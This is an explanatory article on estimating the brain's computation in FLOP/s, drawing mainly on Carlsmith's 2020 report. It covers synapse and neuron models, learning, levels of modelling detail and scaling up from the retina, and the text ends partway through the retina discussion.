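# How much computation underlies biological behaviour, and what that implies for AI capability

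## What does it mean to say how much a brain computes?

An estimate of how much a brain computes states how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to turn the same sensory inputs into the same speech and movement. Most researchers assume that a powerful enough computer with the right program could do this. Such estimates go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, who offered one in 1958. Neuroscientists have since produced them for brain simulations, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have used them to guess when machines might match human abilities. The estimates differ by many factors of ten, partly because so little is known about how brains process information and partly because the question itself is unclear. Carlsmith observed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that people quite often rate the brain in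 computer units and seldom explain what they mean.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. Floating-point is a computer's version of scientific notation (such as 6.02 × 10²³). A count of FLOP measures a total, such as all the arithmetic used to train an AI model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a rate, such as the arithmetic needed each second to run a brain model or an AI system.

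NVIDIA's Rubin, a current AI chip, is rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. This is the 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in NVIDIA's specification for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, divided by the number of chips. A person who did one sum every second, without sleep, would need well over a hundred million years to do what the chip does in one second. For less precise 4-bit numbers, the same division gives 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per chip, which agrees with the single-chip figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The choice of number format therefore changes the rating by slightly more than a factor of ten. Both figures are the maker's peak rates, and real programs usually run below them.

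### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre called the axon to the axon's many endings. There it reaches synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that drift across a very narrow gap and shift the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire.

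Human brains have roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or about 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Modellers often represent a synapse by a single number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size of a spike's effect on the receiving cell. The weight is positive if the spike makes the cell more likely to fire and negative if it makes the cell less likely to fire. Weights change with the activity of the neurons on either side of the synapse, and researchers commonly assume that these changes are the main way a brain stores what it has learned. Brains also signal in other ways, some of them slow and diffuse, and researchers disagree about how much a model has to include.

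### Three costs of catching a ball

Suppose a ten-year-old girl catches a ball. During the two seconds it is in the air, her brain turns a stream of images into movements of her legs, arm and fingers. The running compute is the FLOP/s a computer would need to do her brain's part in this, once the right program exists.

She could not have done it at age one. Years of dropping balls, reaching, walking and looking changed her synapses until she could. The lifetime learning cost is all the computation her brain performed between birth and the day she became competent. She also inherited eyes that focus, muscles controlled by a spinal cord, and a brain that readily learns from moving images. These exist because animals with better-working nervous systems left more offspring over hundreds of millions of years. The search cost is the computation in that process. The term also covers the training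 of an AI model, which is a search for weights that work.

These quantities differ greatly in size. If, for illustration, the brain's running computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough for a human brain's tasks, then two seconds of flight take 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. One Rubin chip at its 16-bit peak could do that in half a second. Ten years contain about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so lifetime learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same chip two and a half years. Evolution's total is harder to calculate, because one first has to decide whose nervous systems to count and whether to count anything else.

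The lifetime figure covers everything the girl's brain did in ten years, including learning to talk and read, because nobody knows how to measure the computation for one skill separately. Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed to run a brain also include an allowance for learning, because a brain keeps changing its synapses while it performs. A typical image-recognition program, by contrast, keeps its weights fixed while in use. Even so, the computation needed to run a skill can't substitute for the computation needed to learn it. A computer fast enough to run a ball-catching program may have no such program to run, and training one takes far more computation than using it.

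### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Even if we consider only the computation needed at run time, an estimate can mean several different things. Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He asked what evidence the brain provides that some number of FLOP/s is enough for a computer with the right program to do any task that a human brain can do. His examples include writing code within an hour to solve a complex problem described in English, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The number has to be enough for each such task, but not for a "superbrain" that combines the best human performance at all of them.

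A task in this sense is a relation between inputs and outputs. A machine passes if it gives the right outputs, regardless of how it works inside or whether it is conscious. If a task needs a body, only the brain's part counts. For the ball, that part is turning the signals that reach the girl's brain into the signals that leave it, not moving her arm.

Carlsmith explains the difference between "enough" and "minimum" with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. You can count its bricks or, if it is steel, try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. If you arrive at 100,000, you know that 100,000 bricks are enough and that the minimum is no higher. You still don't know how much lower it might be, because you studied one example and derived no theory of how few bricks a bridge can need.

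Evolution built the brain under constraints that a programmer does not share, so a cleverer method might do the same tasks with much less computation. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some things people do, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If he is right, a good measurement of the brain's computation would be close to the minimum needed for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

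The distinction matters for forecasting. Knowing the minimum computation needed to match people would let forecasters rule out human-level machines until computers reached it. An amount that is merely sufficient doesn't support that conclusion, because a more efficient program might match people earlier on weaker hardware. Once computers pass the sufficient amount, a human-level program could run on them in principle, but it remains unknown when someone will write or train one.

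The word "equivalent" is also unclear. People can build bridges from brick or steel, but they can't say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge until they know what the number is for. Carlsmith describes four things that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain, and he thinks each has problems.

- **Task performance alone.** The number is whatever it takes to do the brain's tasks by any method at all. This is well defined, but it is the minimum again, and studying one brain does not reveal it.
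- **Task performance in a brain-like way.** The program must also resemble the brain inside. The difficulty is to say how closely.
- **Task performance by a program someone could find.** Only systems that some specified kind of training or engineering could produce will count. This comes closer to what a forecaster wants, at the price of having to know which programs are findable, and by whom.
- **Some other analogy with a manufactured computer.** One might ask, for instance, what rating a maker would print on the brain's specification sheet. Carlsmith argues that such analogies either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise new questions of their own.

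The brain-like meaning is probably the most natural one, but it fails because it doesn't specify how closely a simulation must resemble the brain. Presumably the simulation need not follow every molecule. At the other extreme, it could keep only the division of labour between the left and right hemispheres and do everything within each by the most efficient method available, however alien. If that counts as brain-like, we are back to looking for the minimum computation that would do the job. If it doesn't, the line must fall somewhere in between, and the answer depends on where. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 study of brain emulation, put the requirement at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and at 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically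 uncertain", mainly because nobody knows what level of biological detail a faithful emulation needs.

The brain may not have a single algorithm of its own whose operations we could count. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. A second machine built to play the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way the 6502 does it" might copy each transistor, each logic gate, or only the processor's overall layout. All three descriptions of the chip are correct, but they lead to different counts. Carlsmith also suggests testing any proposed definition on a computer whose FLOP/s rating is already known, a check he credits to Christiano. NVIDIA's V100 chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but simulating it transistor by transistor would require far more. A definition that insists on the lowest level of detail therefore gives the wrong answer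 for the V100, so there is little reason to trust it for a brain.

Writers who need a single number therefore have to choose one by convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which tries to measure the computing resources of whole civilisations, sets one "brain-equivalent" at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take an order of magnitude, but acknowledges that the underlying question has "no canonical answer". Using the term this way is reasonable as long as nobody reads the unit as a measurement.

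### What a figure in FLOP/s leaves out

None of these estimates assumes that neurons do arithmetic. A weather model uses floating-point operations to simulate an atmosphere that does no arithmetic. Carlsmith likewise assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could reproduce what the brain achieves, however the brain does it. Brains are noisy and massively parallel, and they have no central clock. These differences may well affect how much arithmetic a substitute needs, but they do not make the question meaningless.

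FLOP/s doesn't account for the program a machine runs, so Carlsmith qualifies his conclusions with "given the right software". It also leaves out memory (how much a machine can store) and bandwidth (how fast it can move stored data to where the arithmetic happens). Arithmetic units are idle until their data arrives. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep all the FLOP/s in use, but not unlimited amounts. With unlimited memory, a huge table of precomputed answers could replace nearly all the arithmetic.

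Leaving out memory makes a large difference on real machines. If the brain stores its memories in synaptic weights, and each weight takes about one byte, a human brain holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. Carlsmith calculated in 2020 that storing this much would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so the same calculation now gives roughly 350 to 3,500 chips. Yet if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a single Rubin chip can do more than the required arithmetic.

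Researchers who simulate brains run into these limits. They want to run large networks of spiking neurons a hundred times faster than real time, but *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory access and communication between processors prevent this on conventional machines. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer, but sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak. Spikes travel between the processors in many small messages, averaging 357 bytes, while network links of this kind approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

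The 2.4 × 10¹⁶ figure comes from a model that aimed to reproduce the activity of a brain at rest, healthy or epileptic, and performed no tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the computation needed to run a human brain. The figure also depends on a decision about memory. To save space, CerebroSim can recompute a synapse from a random-number formula each time a spike arrives, instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had done something similar in an earlier simulation, because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store his synaptic weights. Both programs perform extra FLOP to save memory, so the same model would have a different FLOP count on a machine with more storage. Recomputing synapses also limits the model's realism, because it works only if the synapses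 never change, and a model that learned from experience would have to store what it had learned.

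## How is an estimate built up from neurons and synapses?

The most common way to estimate how much computation the brain does as it runs is to count signalling events and estimate the arithmetic needed for each. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. It assumes that what happens inside a neuron affects behaviour only through the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that produces the same output signals as a real neuron from the same inputs can therefore replace that neuron, even if it leaves out most of the chemistry. A model of the whole brain needs arithmetic for passing spikes across synapses, for deciding when each neuron fires, for learning, and for whatever other signals cells use.

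### Spikes crossing synapses

For synapses, the calculation is:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by spikes per second (0.1 to 1) and FLOP per spike (1 to 100). The low values give 10¹³ FLOP/s and the high values give 10¹⁷. The range for FLOP per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between these totals.

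The synapse count is uncertain because synapses are only 200 to 500 nanometres across. Researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and in human tissue they begin to decay soon after death.

Firing rates are harder to estimate. Some human neurons can fire more than 300 times a second in slices of tissue, but recordings from living brains mostly show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. One estimate is that over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Carlsmith therefore gave most weight to evidence from the brain's energy supply.

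Each spike lets sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. The energy that brain tissue has left after upkeep therefore limits how many spikes it can fire. Peter Lennie used this limit in 2003 to estimate the firing rate in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. According to Carlsmith, he arrived at an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose values that all tended to lower the estimated energy per spike, the average rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses (about 20 watts), and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. This is the main reason for setting an upper limit of 1 spike per second on the average. Some neurons can still fire very fast while most stay quiet.

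Many older estimates assumed much higher rates. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second (the exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷). At one signal per second, the product would be 2.5 × 10¹⁵. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶, which would fall to 10¹⁴ at one calculation per second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle's 1989 figure of 10¹⁶ assumed 10 impulses per second and would fall to 10¹⁵ at one. These estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent, because they all use the same formula. As Carlsmith points out, if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

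The arithmetic per spike depends on what a synapse does. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also multiply each weight by the activity of the sending unit, which makes two operations. But that activity corresponds roughly to a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey, so the comparison suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike. The numbers don't have to be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

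Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike often releases no chemical, and the probability of release ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. A program could imitate this with a random draw, which takes little computation, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways. The effect of a spike also builds up and fades over some milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 is an allowance rather than a measurement, covering Sarpeshkar's 40 with a margin for anything left out.

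### Events or time steps

The calculation above counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps and update every synapse at every step, whether or not it has received a spike. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, this matches or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. A synapse that receives one spike per second is updated a thousand times per spike, and one that receives a spike every ten seconds is updated ten thousand times.

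The extra updates are necessary only if something important happens at a synapse between spikes. If the synapse's weight stays constant, a program can ignore it until the next spike. A 2009 brain simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every step but synapses only when there was a spike. But if molecules inside the synapse keep changing in ways that affect behaviour, the program has to track them, and much of the saving in computation is lost. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on his choice to count spikes.

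### Deciding when to fire

Although synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, the neurons' own computation can still add substantially to an estimate. A neuron's voltage changes continuously, and most models recalculate it at every time step. A thousand or more updates per second for each neuron can take as much computation as one spike per second at each of its synapses.

A common simple model is called integrate-and-fire. It represents the neuron by a single voltage V, which follows the equation

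τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the current from the synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. In 2004 Izhikevich estimated that such models need 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model uses several equations to describe the ion channels that produce the spike. He estimated that it needs 1,200 FLOP per millisecond.

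The table scales these and some other models up to 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith's rounded figure for the brain. The simplest is the rectified linear unit common in AI, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The two models that require the most computation are meant to reproduce a single cortical cell in detail.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
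|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 to 13,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10⁶ | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network fitted to one simulated cell | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of that cell (very rough) | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

These totals also depend on how often the program does the calculation. Sarpeshkar allowed 1,200 FLOP, enough for one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, but apparently only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, this gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of the figure in the table. Some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons, however, need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to show correctly how neurons synchronise, which would raise the integrate-and-fire total to around 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

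We can judge whether a simple model is good enough by how well it predicts a real neuron's spikes. In one experiment that Carlsmith lists, researchers injected a fluctuating current into cells in a dish. A version of the integrate-and-fire model predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 82 per cent of those of an interneuron, which connects neurons locally. Real neurons don't respond identically each time, so even a perfect model would miss some spikes. But injecting current into the cell body bypasses the branches where most synapses are, and cells in a dish may behave differently from those in a living brain.

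It's also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be, because in most of the brain nobody knows what a given neuron is for. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting human conversation. Someone could predict many of its features, such as common sounds, changes in volume and whose turn it is to speak, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

Researchers know more about a circuit of roughly 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles. Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well. Simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit showed that very different cell properties and synapse strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model can get the rhythm right without copying any one animal's cells exactly. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, pointed out that its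 biological details also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture.

Carlsmith estimates that firing decisions take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and treats 10¹⁵ as a reasonable default. He thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require. He is most uncertain about the neurons' branches, which simple models leave out.

### How complicated is a single neuron?

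These branches, called dendrites, hold most of a neuron's synapses. A point neuron model, such as integrate-and-fire, treats the dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites can also combine signals on the way and produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as cell bodies. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes dendrites that act like logical AND gates. Others can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both at once. A unit that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't compute this function, called "exclusive or".

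More capable dendrites may require only a little more arithmetic. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits the extra computation. A point neuron that adds 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a non-linear function such as a threshold, at 10 FLOP, uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear function before the cell body combines the results in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, the total can't be more than about eleven times that of the point neuron.

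This argument is weaker when the calculation counts spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets about one spike per millisecond and so needs about one addition in that time. If it also has 100 branches that each need one FLOP per millisecond, the total rises about a hundredfold. Constantly updating the branches would therefore offset the reduction in computation from ignoring inactive synapses.

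The strongest evidence for a high estimate comes from a 2020 preprint by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses at length. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated cell would fire and what its voltage would be. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each, and it accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage.

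Most of the difficulty in predicting the simulated cell's behaviour came from its NMDA receptors, whose response to the chemical signal at a synapse depends on the local voltage. Without the receptors' effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's behaviour.

Carlsmith used the larger network's dimensions to calculate how much computation it needs. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time points into 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take about 3.4 million in total. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the network repeats the calculation every millisecond. That gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain of such cells. The whole-brain figure is 20,000 times the top of his range for firing decisions.

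He found the result suggestive but not strong evidence. The network shows that a certain amount of computation is enough to predict the cell, but less might also be enough, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected that a smaller network might exist. Even if predicting the cell requires a large network, the cell may not be able to do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that predicts it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by training a real neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, the case for high estimates would be much stronger.

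*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), by Spieler and colleagues, describes a much smaller model. It has a small set of internal variables that fade slowly and so retain a trace of recent inputs. It reproduced the behaviour of the same kind of simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the seven-layer network has about nine million. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the smaller model needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for 10¹¹ cells. Most of the computation in the earlier estimate therefore seems to have come from using a general-purpose network poorly suited to the task. But even the smaller model would need about 20 times as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, and neither project tested its model against everything a living cell does.

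More recent papers still treat single neurons as complicated. The 2025 review reports that imitating one neuron takes a network with five to eight hidden layers, and calls the simple units of early neural networks "dramatic oversimplifications of real neurons". *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) cites the same work by Beniaguev and colleagues but models populations of neurons by their average firing rates, because such simple models are useful for its purpose. Both choices are reasonable, since the details of single neurons can have little effect on how a large group of them behaves.

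### Learning and other signals

The estimates so far leave out learning because they assume that synaptic weights stay fixed. In the classic account, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. A simple version multiplies the two activities and a learning rate together, then adds the product to the weight. That takes three FLOP, and Carlsmith gives three to five for rules of this kind.

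Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. This roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything similar, partly because a synapse would need information about errors made elsewhere. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which separate compartments of the dendrites give synapses this information locally. In these models, the dendrites' complexity mainly serves learning. If that is right, an estimate that includes dendrites under both firing and learning may count some of the same computation twice.

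Other proposals would require more computation. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi suggested that each synapse has several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that it can learn new things without quickly losing old ones. Carlsmith estimated very roughly that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses.

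Two kinds of evidence suggest that learning adds only a modest amount of computation to the estimate. First, many of the lasting changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Second, Lennie estimated that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. The energy evidence is weak, because a process can use very little energy and still take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as his upper value for synaptic transmission.

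Brain cells also communicate without ordinary synapses. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They affect behaviour, but many spread slowly and reach many cells at once, so a model can represent them with far fewer numbers than it needs for individual synapses. Some are also released infrequently. For example, a neuron that makes the hormone oxytocin releases a packet of it only once every few seconds.

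Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may also process information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's actions are having no effect and eventually make it change its behaviour. But the human brain has about as many glia as neurons, and one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Even if each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would roughly double at most, a small change for an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude.

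Electrical synapses are harder to leave out of the estimate. They let current flow directly between two cells, so a model may have to update them at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, one electrical synapse would need as many updates as a thousand ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. Unless electrical synapses are about a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones, they would account for most of the computation. Carlsmith expects them to add little, but mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat their role as minor.

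He concludes that these other signals don't change the total much. Strictly, the budgets for synapses, firing and learning add up to between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he keeps the overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are too rough to justify adjusting it by a factor of three.

### How much detail does a model need?

All of this assumes that signals between cells are the right level of detail. The table fills in some of the levels between the two extremes of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, as Carlsmith reports them:

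| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome (the small molecules involved in the cells' chemistry) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is higher than Carlsmith's range largely because it is based on updating every element at each time step. Carlsmith also noticed that the figure doesn't fit the method used in the rest of their table, which would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ elements at 10 FLOP each, updated 1,000 times a second). Estimates at the molecular level are even less settled. The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a real-time molecular simulation of the brain, some 13 orders of magnitude below Sandberg and Bostrom's highest figure.

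An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation suggested that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, two levels whose computing requirements differ by seven orders of magnitude. Most participants were already interested in emulation, and they were considering how to copy a brain, which may take more detail than matching what it can do.

The right level could also be higher than the single neuron. About ten variables can often describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. This may be because single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent the same thing. A digital computer might need only one number for the whole group. Carlsmith considered this one of the most important ways his estimate might be too high, and said it would be his first choice for further study.

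Counting parts would greatly overestimate the computing power of the V100 chip discussed earlier, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. We can't use that ratio to correct an estimate for the brain, because neurons aren't transistors. An estimate can also be too low, since a model that leaves out something essential may need little computation only because it wouldn't work.

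### Who has to prove what?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found that much of their disagreement came from their starting assumptions about how much detail a model needs. Some, such as the neuroscientist Markus Meister, start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start with the complexity of real cells and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. The available evidence is rarely enough to persuade either side, so both tend to keep their starting views. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm, thinks that with so much uncertainty, people should focus on the worst case, meaning the highest estimates.

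Experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Two thought that evolution probably made human brains by recombining simple cells, because human neurons look much like those in very simple animals. De Schutter replied that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the complexity is there for good reasons. Several experts admitted that views on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend partly on gut feeling, training, or a wish for their own research to matter.

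Carlsmith responds by separating how scientists should study the brain from how to predict what they will find. A neuroscientist may have good reason to build detailed models even if simple ones eventually prove adequate. But being unable to rule out a high estimate doesn't make it the best guess. This seems right, but it applies equally to low estimates. No one has built a model from simple neurons that can do everything a person can, so low estimates also rest on extrapolation.

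Overall, he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The second claim also relies on physical limits to how much a brain running on 20 watts can compute. Both probabilities are personal judgements. He adds that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards lower numbers.

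Recent papers still use different figures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶, the middle of a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It gets the low end by counting only spikes that cross synapses, and higher estimates by adding dendrites and then the slower signals from neuromodulators and glia. This range overlaps with Carlsmith's, but the reasoning differs. He gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ from the spikes alone, at one FLOP each, and thinks that neuromodulators and glia add little.

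Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give a figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than 6,000 times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. They simulated small spherical groups of connected neurons, with only five or ten neurons in their main examples, and found long repeating patterns of activity. They then proposed that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns, and calculated what a whole brain could do if it worked this way. Their figure therefore depends on an untested theory, and it describes a capacity rather than the arithmetic needed for any task.

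## Do other methods give the same answer?

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s depends on spikes and synapses being the right things to count. He also looked at three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the machine's computation to the whole brain. The limit method calculates the most computation that physics allows on the brain's energy supply. The communication method starts from how fast signals move through the brain.

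### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. It compares neighbouring parts of the image and sends the results to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as doing two jobs that he knew from robot vision, detecting edges and detecting movement. In his experience, each detection took a program about 100 calculations. He allowed each ganglion cell ten detections per second, because people stop seeing separate frames at about that rate:

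10⁶ cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec then used weight to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. He took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times heavier, and rounded this up to 100,000. Multiplying the retina's 10⁹ calculations per second by 10⁵ gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are doubtful. The retina does more than find edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to very different light levels, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times heavier and lowers the result to 4 × 10¹².

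Weight may not be the right basis for scaling. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as many synapses. Moravec preferred mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg replied in 1998 that the two tissues are built too differently to compare fairly by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith applied all these options to Moravec's figure for the retina and got 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

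The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It has to fit inside the eye and let light through to its deepest layer. It performs one fixed set of tasks, and its connections probably change less with experience than those in the rest of the brain. Signals in the retina travel mostly in one direction, while the cortex has more connections and many loops. If learning and loops account for much of the brain's computation, scaling up from the retina gives too low an estimate. Moravec thought the estimate might instead be too high, because vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

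### Why newer retina models give higher figures

More recent models of the retina need far more computation than Moravec estimated. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8.

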